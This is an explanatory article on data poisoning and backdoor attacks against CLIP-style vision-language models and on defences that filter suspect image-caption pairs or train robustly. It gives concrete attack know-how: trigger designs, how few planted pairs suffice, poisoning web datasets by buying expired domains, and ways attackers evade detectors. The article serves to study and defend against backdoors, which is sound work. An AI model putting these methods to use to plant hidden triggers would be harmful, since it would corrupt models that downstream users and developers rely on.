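# Filtering Suspected Poisoned Samples Before Retraining, or Robust Training, for CLIP-Style Vision-Language Models

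## How a few poisoned image-caption pairs corrupt a CLIP model

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method of training computer vision models on images from the web and their accompanying text. OpenAI introduced it in 2021 with a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and the name now covers any model of the same design. Earlier image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories from hand-labelled images. A CLIP model learns from captions as they appear on the web and can then sort images into any categories described in words. Developers also build CLIP models into larger systems that handle images and text, and a fault in the CLIP model can carry over to those systems.

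Nobody checks all 400 million captions used to train CLIP, so anyone who controls an image on a page that a crawler visits can add poisoned pairs to the training data. A few such pairs can give the trained model a hidden fault. A developer who suspects poisoning has two main options. The first is to score every pair, remove the suspicious ones and train a new model on the rest. The second is to keep all the data and use a training procedure that prevents the poisoned pairs from corrupting the model. Both options depend on how CLIP learns.

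### How CLIP learns

A CLIP model consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), called a representation or embedding, and scales it to length one. The two vectors have the same number of entries, so the model can compare an image with a sentence directly by taking the inner product of their representations, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (identical).

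Training goes through the data in batches. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the contrastive loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_j^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_k^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}
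$$

where $z_j^I$ is the representation of image $j$, $z_j^T$ is the representation of its caption, and $\tau$, the temperature, is a learned number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The first sum runs over the images and compares each image's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to every caption in the batch. The second sum does the same for the captions. The loss falls when matching images and captions move together and mismatched ones move apart.

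A made-up batch of three pairs shows what happens when one of them is a plant. Two pairs are honest. The third joins a street photo, with a small coloured square in one corner, to the caption "a photo of a banana". Early in training the similarities might look like this:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a bridge over a river" | "a photo of a banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bridge photo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
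| Street photo with square | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, the three exponentials for the dog photo are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0. Its own caption gets 20.1 out of 23.8, or 84%, so the photo adds −log 0.84, about 0.17, to the loss. The bridge photo adds the same. For the street photo, the exponentials are 2.7, 2.7 and 1.0, so its own caption gets only 16% and the term is 1.86. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.24, 0.24 and 1.10 for the three captions. The six terms add up to 3.78, so their average, the loss, is 0.63. The planted pair accounts for 78% of it. Pulling the street photo and the banana caption together would reduce the loss most, and no term in the formula depends on whether the caption is true.

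A single poisoned street photo would have little effect on how the model treats other images. But when a few hundred different photos have only the square in common, it becomes the feature that best predicts the word "banana", and the image encoder learns to place any picture containing the square near banana captions.

Researchers test a trained model in two ways. In zero-shot classification, they write a caption for every class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a bridge") and, without further training, assign each test image to the class whose caption representation is most similar to the image's. A linear probe uses only the image encoder. Researchers freeze it, run labelled images through it and train a linear classifier on the resulting representations. Both tests usually use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

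### Backdoors and targeted poisoning

A backdoor attack targets any image that carries a trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and pairs them with captions that name the target class. The best-studied trigger is a visible patch, typically 16 by 16 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, or less than 1% of its area. Other triggers are harder to see. A blended trigger is a second picture laid faintly over the whole image, a warping trigger bends the image slightly, and a colour filter shifts its tones. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the captions unchanged and adds the trigger only to images whose captions already mention the target class. The images and captions still match, which makes the attack harder to detect with defences that look for mismatches.

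In targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger, the attacker picks one image and plants copies of it in the training data with captions that describe something else. The aim is for the model to misclassify that image and behave normally otherwise.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, ran all of these attacks on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), about 3 million web image-caption pairs, of which they could still download 2.3 million. They took the poisoning rates for the patch and targeted attacks from earlier work and ran a coarse search for the lowest rate at which each of the others succeeded. The attack success rates below are zero-shot, with two image encoders, a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and a ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer).

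| Attack | Poisoning rate, ResNet-50 | Attack success | Poisoning rate, ViT-B/16 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Blended image | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.1% | 95.8% |
| Warping | 0.1% | 83.8% | 0.1% | 12.2% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 0.1% | 41.4% |
| Clean-label patch | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0.07% | 19.0% |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.01% | 100.0% | 0.01% | 100.0% |

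On the ResNet-50, the subtler triggers needed about ten times as many planted pairs as the patch did, and several of them barely worked on the transformer. Most defence papers use the ResNet-50, where the attacks are strongest. Nearly all of them deal with poisoned images, but attackers can also poison the captions, as *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) does.

### How few pairs are enough

The widely quoted figures come from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), which trained ResNet-50 models on CC3M for 30 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 1,024. With 300 patched images among 3 million pairs (0.01%), the backdoor worked on about half of the test images. Targeted poisoning with three planted images (0.0001%) succeeded in 40% of attempts.

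Later groups got much higher success from the same attack. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained on CC3M for 64 epochs in batches of 128 and reached 98.1% success with 300 patched images and 95.3% with only 75, a poisoning rate of 0.0025%. Longer training probably explains part of the gap, though the optimiser and batch size also differed. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since Huang and colleagues took their settings from Carlini and Terzis and still reached 100% at 0.01%. A "minimum poisoning rate" therefore applies only to the training recipe used to measure it, and 0.01% is not a safe threshold.

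The number of poisoned pairs may also matter more than their percentage of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number of patched images at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, the backdoor stayed about equally strong, as measured by the similarity between representations of triggered images. With 75 patched images, it weakened only when the dataset exceeded a million pairs. Similarly, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of malicious documents needed to poison a language model hardly changed between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on proportionally more data.

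For targeted poisoning of CLIP, it is less clear whether the number of poisoned images needed stays constant as the training set grows. Attacks with 15 planted images in a set of 15 million succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 40% for three in 3 million. Each figure comes from 32 trained models, so some of that gap could be noise, but the results don't support a constant number.

### Why web captions make the attack easy

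The usual comparison with CLIP makes supervised learning look more resistant to poisoning than it is. Carlini and Terzis say that attacks on supervised learning must poison about 1% of the training data, a hundred times the rate in their own backdoor attack, but that figure comes from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker cannot change labels because human reviewers would notice. An attacker who can set the labels needs very few samples. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a backdoor in a face recognition system that took about 50 poisoned samples among 600,000, or 0.008%, and worked more than 90% of the time.

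Much of CLIP's fragility comes from its training data. Web captions serve as labels, but strangers write them and nobody reviews them, so an attacker can write false ones. CLIP copes with the many false captions already on the web because random errors largely cancel out. Planted pairs don't cancel out because they all tie the same visual feature to the same word.

CLIP's training method itself seems to add to its vulnerability. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), which introduced the robust training method SafeCLIP, argues that a single pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough to corrupt the model, whereas a supervised model needs several epochs. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, image-caption similarity no longer separated poisoned from clean pairs after one epoch. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against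 Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which introduced another such method, RoCLIP, held instead that the attack succeeds only if the model trains on the poisoned pairs consistently. If one pass is enough, a defence that only interrupts exposure from time to time probably offers weak protection.

Model size also affects whether the attack works. Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor a model with 1 million parameters, had mixed results at 5 million, and succeeded every time at 30 million.

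CLIP is in one respect harder to poison than a supervised classifier, because the attacker can't set the image's label directly. The attacker needs training to move the image's embedding towards the caption's, but moving the caption's embedding towards the image's reduces the loss just as well and leaves the image encoder unharmed. Attackers therefore use many different captions for the same target, so that moving one visual feature is easier than moving all the captions.

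### What it costs to poison a web dataset

These attacks assume that the attacker can get pairs into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether that is realistic. The maintainers of large image-caption datasets usually publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the domains on the list have expired, and whoever buys one decides what later users download from it. The researchers estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets of roughly 400 and 750 million pairs. (Huang and colleagues cite the same work for a figure of $10.) For $1,000, the share rises to at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.08% of CC3M.

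An attacker who buys domains can change the images but not the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing images is enough. They picked images whose captions already mentioned the target class, replaced 1,000 of them in a local copy of LAION-400M, and trained a CLIP model for 32 epochs. Targeted poisoning succeeded 60% of the time with only 0.00025% of the dataset poisoned. This is one of the few results at the scale companies train at, and it covers only targeted poisoning.

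The researchers also searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already done this and found none. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted the integrity checks they recommended, which let users verify that an image is the one the maintainer originally saw. These checks don't detect image-caption pairs that were malicious from the start.

### The defender's position

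The defender is the developer who trains the model. In Huang and colleagues' setting, the defender controls the whole training process but does not know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate or whether any given pair is clean. The attacker can add pairs but cannot interfere with training. The RoCLIP and SafeCLIP papers assume that the attacker also knows the model's architecture and training settings. RoCLIP caps the poison at 1% of the data, while SafeCLIP caps it at 0.15% for backdoors and 0.05% for targeted poisoning. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives the defender pretrained image and text encoders, which is a real advantage if those encoders are clean.

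In filter-and-retrain, the defender scores every pair for suspicion, for instance by how isolated its representation is, removes the highest-scoring share of the dataset and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. The scores often come from a first model that the defender trains on the suspect data and then discards. The filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned pairs. If it catches 95% of 1,500, 75 remain, and Bansal and colleagues got a backdoor that worked 95% of the time with 75 poisoned pairs in CC3M.

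Robust training leaves the poisoned pairs in the dataset and changes how the model learns from it. RoCLIP periodically pairs images with substitute captions, and SafeCLIP withholds the image-caption loss from pairs that look risky. (*Safe-CLIP* (2023) is a different method, which makes a trained model less sensitive to sexual and other unsafe content.) The defender never has to make a final decision about which pairs are malicious, but every clean pair also goes through the altered procedure, and the model may learn less from it. Robust training overlaps somewhat with filtering, since SafeCLIP has to score pairs to determine which ones to treat as risky.

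Researchers judge both approaches by the final model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test images, and a good defence keeps it close to that of a model trained normally. That baseline is low in these experiments. A ResNet-50 trained on CC3M gets about 17% to 19% on zero-shot ImageNet, against 59.6% for the ResNet-50 that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs. A drop of two points is therefore a loss of more than a tenth of the CC3M model's accuracy.

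For a backdoor, attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. For targeted poisoning, it is the share of attempts that succeed, and the number of attempts is often small. The RoCLIP and SafeCLIP papers both report a rate of 93.75% for undefended models, which is consistent with 15 successes in 16 attempts.

Attack success and clean accuracy mean little unless they are considered together. Bansal and colleagues took a model with a patch backdoor and trained it further on 100,000 clean pairs, using losses that compared images only with images and captions only with captions. Attack success fell from 99.9% to 0.9%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 19.1% to 13.1%, because the model had forgotten much of how images relate to text.

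## How outlier scores and other signals identify suspect samples

To filter a dataset, a defender needs a score that ranks nearly every poisoned pair above nearly every clean one. Huang and colleagues found such scores in outlier detection, which searches for points unlike the rest of a dataset. A CLIP model trained on poisoned data tends to place the poisoned images far from everything else, so they score high on measures of isolation.

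### Scoring an image by its neighbours

The defender first trains an ordinary CLIP model on the whole untrusted dataset, poison included, and uses it only to compute representations. The defender then draws a random batch of 2,048 pairs and scores each image in it, using all the other image and caption representations in the batch as reference points. The defender repeats this until every image in the dataset has a score.

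Huang and colleagues tried four scores. The simplest is the k-distance, $d_k(q)$, the distance from the query $q$ to its $k$-th nearest reference point. They set $k$ to 16, so an image is suspicious if its sixteenth-nearest neighbour is far away. This score can wrongly flag clean images in sparse regions. A clean photograph of an unusual subject may have few close neighbours, and so may the images around it.

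The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing the query's k-distance with the k-distances of its own neighbours:

$$
\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}
$$

Here $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the query's $k$ nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means the query is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a higher score means it is more isolated.

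Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of points grows as the radius around the query widens. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random reference point lies within distance $r$ of the query, then

$$
\text{LID}(q) = \lim_{r \to 0^+} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}
$$

For points spread evenly over a flat sheet, $F(r)$ grows as $r^2$ and the formula gives 2. In general, if $F(r)$ grows as $r^m$, it gives $m$. With a finite sample, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from the query to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

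$$
\widehat{\text{LID}}(q) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}
$$

Huang and colleagues treated a high LID as suspicious. They also tried dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), which combines LID with SLOF:

$$
\text{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\text{LID}}(o)}
$$

The exponent converts a ratio of distances into a ratio of densities. In four dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 16, so if one point's 16th-nearest neighbour is twice as far away as another's, the region around the first point is one sixteenth as dense. SLOF is the special case in which every local dimensionality is 1.

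Suppose a poisoned image has a k-distance of 0.9 and its neighbours each have one of 0.5. Every term in the SLOF sum is 0.9/0.5, so the score is 1.8. If the local dimensionality around the neighbours is 4, DAO is 1.8⁴, or about 10.5. A clean image in the same region with a k-distance of 0.55 has a SLOF of 1.1 and a DAO of about 1.5. DAO widens the gap between the two images but leaves their order unchanged, and a filter that removes the highest-scoring few per cent uses only the order. The two scores can rank images differently only where dimensionality or density varies across the data.

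### Why poisoned images look isolated when they are rare

Training pulls all the triggered images towards captions about the same thing, so they form a tight cluster far from the clean data. Each image in the cluster has close neighbours in the full dataset, but a random batch seldom contains many of them. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, if one pair in a batch of 1,024 is poisoned, the chance that the other 1,023 are all clean is $0.9999^{1023}$, or about 0.90. For a batch of 2,048 it is about 0.81. When the others are all clean, the poisoned image's nearest neighbours in the batch are far away, whereas a clean photo of a dog has other dog photos nearby. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 2,048 contains only about two other poisoned pairs on average, too few to make up the image's sixteen nearest neighbours.

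Huang and colleagues used batches to save computation, but the batches probably help detection as well. At the 0.01% rate, their dataset held about 230 poisoned pairs, so a search through all of it could find sixteen poisoned neighbours for each poisoned image. (The scores do hold up at rates well above 0.1%, though not at every rate.)

Poisoned samples are isolated because the model was trained on them. A model that had never learned the trigger would place a street photo with a small square in the corner among other street photos. So the method works only if the attack at least partly succeeded on the model that computes the scores.

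### Detection results by trigger and encoder

The main measure in these experiments is detection AUC, the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table also shows the share of clean pairs the defender would have to discard to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. All results are for CC3M at the poisoning rates Huang and colleagues used for their attacks, 0.01% to 0.1%.

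| Attack | ResNet-50: SLOF AUC | ResNet-50: clean pairs lost at 95% caught (SLOF) | ViT-B/16: k-distance AUC | ViT-B/16: SLOF AUC | ViT-B/16: DAO AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 0.25% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| Blended image | 99.9% | 0.03% | 99.7% | 88.4% | 84.5% |
| Warping | 99.9% | 0.30% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Colour filter | 99.6% | 0.27% | 99.1% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.7% | 4.36% | 78.3% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
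| Clean-label patch | 97.1% | 11.23% | 69.2% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 0.06% | 95.7% | 98.5% | 98.2% |

With the ResNet-50, the k-distance, SLOF and DAO are within 0.4 points of one another on every attack. Isolation forest, an older method that looks for samples unlike the dataset as a whole, comes close to them on most. With the transformer, the k-distance beats DAO on most single triggers, including by 15 points on the blended image. Based on these results, a defender has no reason to prefer DAO, even though it has the better theoretical justification.

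LID did much worse. Its AUC was 99.3% for the patch on the ResNet-50 but only 43% to 61% for the single triggers at 0.1%. This drop may be due to the poisoning rate rather than the triggers. The rate was ten times higher in the single-trigger attacks than in the patch attack, and when Huang and colleagues raised the patch's rate to 0.1% as well, its LID AUC fell to 69.8%.

A filter with a high AUC can still discard a lot of clean data, because clean pairs vastly outnumber poisoned ones. For the patch on the ResNet-50, catching 95% of about 230 poisoned pairs means discarding 0.25% of 2.3 million clean ones, or roughly 5,750. This is a small loss, even though 96% of the discarded pairs are clean. The AUC for the clean-label attack is only slightly lower, at 97.1%, but catching 95% of its roughly 1,600 poisoned pairs means discarding about 258,000 clean ones, and about 80 poisoned pairs remain.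 Bansal and colleagues needed only 75 for a working patch backdoor, though with ordinary poisoned captions and a longer training run.

Clean-label poison is probably harder to find because a triggered photo of a banana naturally belongs near other banana photos. The gap widened on larger datasets. With a ResNet-50 trained on CC12M, a set of about 12 million web pairs, SLOF's AUC for the clean-label attack was 89.7%, and on RedCaps, a set of similar size from Reddit posts, it was 89.3%. For most of the other attacks, the AUC stayed above 99%, although it fell to 93.7% for the patch attack on RedCaps. The clean-label attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on both datasets.

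It is also unclear why detection works less well with the transformer. Some attacks barely work on it, leaving less to detect, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. The patch attack succeeded almost every time on the transformer and was still harder to detect than on the ResNet-50. The warping attack still gave a k-distance AUC of 98.5% on the transformer, even though it mostly failed.

Because of this difference, and because the defender controls training, Huang and colleagues advise using a ResNet-50 to find the suspect pairs and then training any encoder on the rest. The ResNet-50 is used only to produce a list of suspects, so it need not resemble the final model. This advice assumes that the ResNet-50 learns whatever the attacker planted. It did in their tests, where every attack succeeded at least 67% of the time on the ResNet-50. However, an attacker could design poison that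 works on a transformer and leaves the ResNet-50 mostly unaffected, and Huang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

One experiment used an attacker who knows about the detector and adds the SLOF score of the poisoned images to the training loss, so that training pushes these images towards ordinary-looking neighbourhoods. Detection improved slightly, to an AUC of 100%. This result offers limited reassurance, because someone who only plants data cannot change the loss, and the experiment did not cover images crafted in advance to resemble their neighbours.

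### Loss, image masks and SafeCLIP's selection step

Huang and colleagues compared their scores with two detectors from supervised learning and with the step SafeCLIP uses to decide which pairs are risky. The figures below are AUCs with the ResNet-50 on CC3M.

| Attack | ABL | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP's selection | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 27.9% | 97.2% | 83.4% | 99.9% |
| Blended image | 60.1% | 99.6% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
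| Warping | 56.1% | 99.2% | 85.8% | 99.9% |
| Colour filter | 61.7% | 98.3% | 46.4% | 99.6% |
| Clean-label patch | 63.5% | 48.7% | 46.9% | 97.1% |
| Targeted poisoning | 55.4% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags the samples with the lowest training loss, because supervised classifiers learn backdoors faster than they learn real categories. In CLIP, a pair's loss also depends on the other pairs in its batch, which adds noise. Huang and colleagues averaged the loss over ten epochs. For the patch, the AUC is well below 50%, so the poisoned pairs tended to have a higher average loss than the clean ones. The planted pair in the earlier three-pair example also started with most of the loss.

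Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that reproduces the model's output, and scores the image by the size of that part. It did well on the ResNet-50 except against the clean-label attack. In supervised learning, a small part indicates a backdoor, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite in CLIP and reversed the score. On the transformer, the reversed score had an AUC of 8.4% for the patch, so the original direction would have given 91.6%. A defender who doesn't know which pairs are poisoned can't tell which direction is right.

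SafeCLIP's selection step scores pairs by image-caption similarity after a short warm-up. Its AUCs are lower and vary widely between triggers. AUC is a harsh test, though, because SafeCLIP only needs a subset with little poison and does not have to rank every pair correctly.

### An accidental backdoor in CC3M

Outlier scores also flag pairs that nobody planted. When Huang and colleagues scored the original, unpoisoned CC3M, the highest-ranked images included many placeholders for unavailable images, still paired with the original captions. They also included 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which made up about 0.03% of the dataset. The patch backdoor Huang and colleagues tested required only about 230 planted pairs.

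To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, the researchers searched for a pattern that moves other images towards the cake caption when pasted onto them. The pattern they recovered from their own CC3M model worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images, and one from a public CC12M model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source CLIP project, worked on 98.9%. As a control, they ran two searches for the great white shark, which nobody had planted as a trigger, and the resulting patterns worked on 45.4% and 13.1% of images. The comparison is not quite fair because the cake search started from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches started from random noise. Still, the gap is large, and the cake's repeated images and identical captions are the conditions required for a backdoor.

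### Comparing an image with its caption

Most poisoned pairs join an image to a caption about something else, so a defender can look for that mismatch. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) proposes a filter that measures the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between image and caption, using a pretrained CLIP model separate from the one under attack. On Flickr-PASCAL, a small set with captions by paid annotators, clean pairs centred on a distance of about 0.75 and poisoned pairs on about 0.85, and the filter's cut-off was 0.80.

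This filter needs a clean CLIP model. In a model trained on the suspect data, the poisoned images and captions would already have moved close together in embedding space, which Yang and colleagues found happens within an epoch. A public CLIP model works only if its own training data did not contain the same poison. The cut-off is also hard to set. The paper suggests hand-labelling a random sample to choose it, but at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a sample of 10,000 pairs would contain one poisoned pair on average, so the defender would in effect be fitting the cut-off to ordinary bad captions.

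In later tests on web captions, the filter detected crude attacks better than careful ones. Chen and colleagues ran it on CC3M with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, and its AUC was above 99% for seven of nine attacks. It fell to 90.1% for BadCLIP, which optimises the trigger so that triggered images already resemble the target caption, and to 78.6% for a clean-label attack. Even where the AUC was high, the tails of the score distributions overlapped, so catching every poisoned pair meant discarding between 29% and 65% of the clean data. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of filter on several datasets. On a 100,000-pair subset of CC3M, the filter removed 97.4% of patch-backdoor pairs along with 4.6% of clean ones, but only 26.3% of the poisoned pairs from BadCLIP++, a later version of BadCLIP.

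*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the similarity score with questions about the image. A language model (GPT-3.5-turbo) writes questions that test a label. For "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed to fly. InstructBLIP, a model that takes both images and text, answers each question from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that fit the label. If fewer than half fit, the defender removes the sample. The method does not train on the suspect data, so the result does not depend on how rare the poison is or whether a model has learned the trigger.

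Zhu and colleagues tested VDC on images with class labels. Averaged over six triggers, VDC caught 99.9% of the poisoned samples in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and wrongly flagged 2.75% of the clean ones. On 100 ImageNet classes, it caught 99.9% and wrongly flagged 1.55%. On ten dog breeds, where the labels are easy to confuse, it caught 98.7% and wrongly flagged 4.12%. After they retrained a supervised classifier on the filtered CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 98.0% to 1.6%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 93%.

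VDC is harder to apply to captions than to class labels. The language model has to write only ten sets of questions for ten classes, but with millions of different captions it must write a set for nearly every pair. Web captions also often say things that nobody could confirm from the picture, which probably explains VDC's results in the tests by Li and colleagues. On the CC3M subset, it flagged about 31% of the clean pairs. It caught 98.4% of the patch poison but only 32% of the targeted poison, no better than removing pairs at random. Zhu and colleagues themselves say that VDC is unsuitable for clean-label attacks, where there is no mismatch to find. Newer models would presumably answer better than the 2023 models they used, but that wouldn't help against clean-label attacks.

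### A conformal test that also uses the poisoned captions

Poisoned captions resemble one another because attackers usually build them from templates around a single word. CASCADE, a 2026 detector by Chen and colleagues, uses image-caption mismatch to find a small group of likely poisoned samples, then looks for other captions like those in the group.

For each pair, a pretrained CLIP model computes the image representation $x^e$ and the caption representation $t^e$. A pretrained captioning module then maps $x^e$ to $\hat{t}^e$, roughly the representation of the caption that the image ought to have. The mismatch score is

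$$
\Delta = \left|\cos(x^e, \hat{t}^e) - \cos(x^e, t^e)\right|
$$

Subtracting a pair's actual similarity from the similarity expected for its image corrects for images that match every caption poorly. CASCADE fits a mixture of three bell curves to the scores. It accepts a pair as clean if the probability that it belongs to the lowest curve is above 0.8. It sets aside the 100 pairs with the largest mismatch as a reference group of likely poison and leaves the rest undecided.

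Each undecided caption then gets a score $\alpha$, which is one minus its average similarity to the 100 reference captions. A low $\alpha$ means that the caption resembles the suspected poison. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error rates to such comparisons, turns the score into a p-value:

$$
p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}}{1 + 100}
$$

The $\alpha_i$ are the scores of the reference captions, each measured against the other 99. CASCADE labels a pair clean if $p$ is at most a chosen level $\varepsilon$. If a poisoned pair is exchangeable with the reference group (that is, drawn from the same distribution), CASCADE wrongly labels it clean with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

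The case for CASCADE rests on its measured performance, because its guarantee is narrower than it looks and could let many poisoned pairs through. The reference group consists of the 100 most extreme mismatches, so it is not a random sample of the poison, and only 92% to 98% of its members were poisoned in the tests. The guarantee also doesn't cover pairs that the mismatch score has already accepted as clean, because they are never tested. At 0.5% poisoning, CC3M holds roughly 16,500 poisoned pairs, so an $\varepsilon$ of 5% would let about 825 through. With 100 reference captions, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101, so $\varepsilon$ can't usefully go below about 1%. That would still let about 165 through, enough for a working backdoor in some of the experiments described earlier.

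Across nine attacks on CC3M at 0.5% poisoning, Chen and colleagues report an average AUC of 98.7%. Catching every poisoned pair meant discarding 5.8% of clean pairs on average. The AUC was 99.99% for seven of the attacks, but lower for the clean-label attack (94.5%) and BadCLIP (93.6%). After training on the pairs that CASCADE kept, attack success averaged 0.12%, against 80.4% with no defence, and zero-shot ImageNet accuracy was 58.2%, against 59.7% for clean training. No ResNet-50 reaches that accuracy when trained on CC3M alone, so these models must have started from pretrained weights. The results therefore show that CASCADE can protect fine-tuning on poisoned data, but they don't cover training a new model from scratch.

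Chen and colleagues' comparison of CASCADE with DAO, Huang and colleagues' method, is unreliable. They say they re-ran every defence with a ResNet-50 at 0.5% poisoning, but their AUCs for DAO on the patch, blended, warping and striped-pattern triggers match, to the last digit, those Huang and colleagues published for the ViT-B/16 at 0.1%. The published ResNet-50 figures for those triggers are between 99.7% and 99.9%. Some of Chen and colleagues' numbers also contradict each other. For the patch, they give DAO a false-positive rate of 2.06% with all the poison caught, which implies an AUC of at least 97.9%, but they list 95.3%. CASCADE may well be as good as its own results suggest, but those results don't show that it beats DAO.

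Chen and colleagues also attacked their own detector. They optimised the trigger so that triggered images resembled the target class, and replaced the template captions with paraphrases or new descriptions. The AUC fell to 93.9–95.8%, and attack success after training rose to 8.5–11.0%. Varying the captions also weakened the backdoor somewhat, reducing undefended attack success from 90.3% to 78.7%.

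### Searching for what the poisoned pairs share

Li and colleagues start from the argument that an attacker can disguise any single pair but can't disguise what makes the set work. A few hundred pairs change a model only if their effects on training add up. For one linear layer of the network, the gradient from pair $i$ is the product of its input $h_i$ and the error signal at the output, $\delta_i$, so the agreement between the updates from two pairs factorises:

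$$
\langle g_i, g_j\rangle = \langle h_i, h_j\rangle\,\langle \delta_i, \delta_j\rangle
$$

Poisoned pairs all push the output towards the same target, so their error signals point in the same direction. If their inputs are also similar, their updates reinforce one another. The attacker therefore needs a pattern that recurs across the poisoned pairs, in the images, the captions or the relation between them.

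Their detector, TraceGuard, searches for traces of such patterns without training on the suspect data, using a frozen public CLIP model (ViT-B/32). It computes six features. Two of them measure whether pairs that are close in one modality are also close in the other. For the ten pairs whose images are nearest to image $i$, for example, it averages the similarity between their captions and caption $i$:

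$$
S_{x \to y}(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_x(i)} \langle e_y(y_i), e_y(y_j)\rangle
$$

A low value means that similar pictures have quite different captions. Two more features measure other kinds of disagreement between the image and caption neighbourhoods. The remaining two measure how often a phrase in the caption recurs across the dataset, and how much better the caption fits its neighbourhood once that phrase is deleted.

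No single feature exposes every attack, so TraceGuard combines several features into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each pair in their top 10%. It chooses how many pairs to remove by looking for a point where that count drops, then adjusts the selection using phrases that are common among the suspects and rare elsewhere. The defender does not have to supply a poisoning rate. Li and colleagues derive that successful poison must have a shared effect on training, but they treat whether a frozen encoder will reveal that effect as a question to test.

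Across 19 attacks, some of which target models that generate text about images, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned data and 5.4% of the clean data. The table gives results for six attacks on CLIP-style pre-training. Each entry shows the share of poisoned pairs removed, then the share of clean pairs removed.

| Attack | Similarity filter | VDC | Huang and colleagues' detector | TraceGuard |
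|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.4% / 4.6% | 98.4% / 31.0% | 4.8% / 5.0% | 100.0% / 4.5% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% / 4.8% | 32.0% / 31.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 4.8% |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% / 3.6% | 94.9% / 31.0% | 13.2% / 5.0% | 99.2% / 3.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% / 4.9% | 89.7% / 31.0% | 6.3% / 4.9% | 100.0% / 4.7% |
| ToxicTextCLIP (poisoned captions) | 93.7% / 4.1% | 93.8% / 31.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 91.3% / 4.1% |
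| C² Attack (an ordinary visual concept as trigger) | 1.1% / 5.1% | 18.3% / 25.2% | 4.4% / 4.7% | 99.6% / 4.0% |

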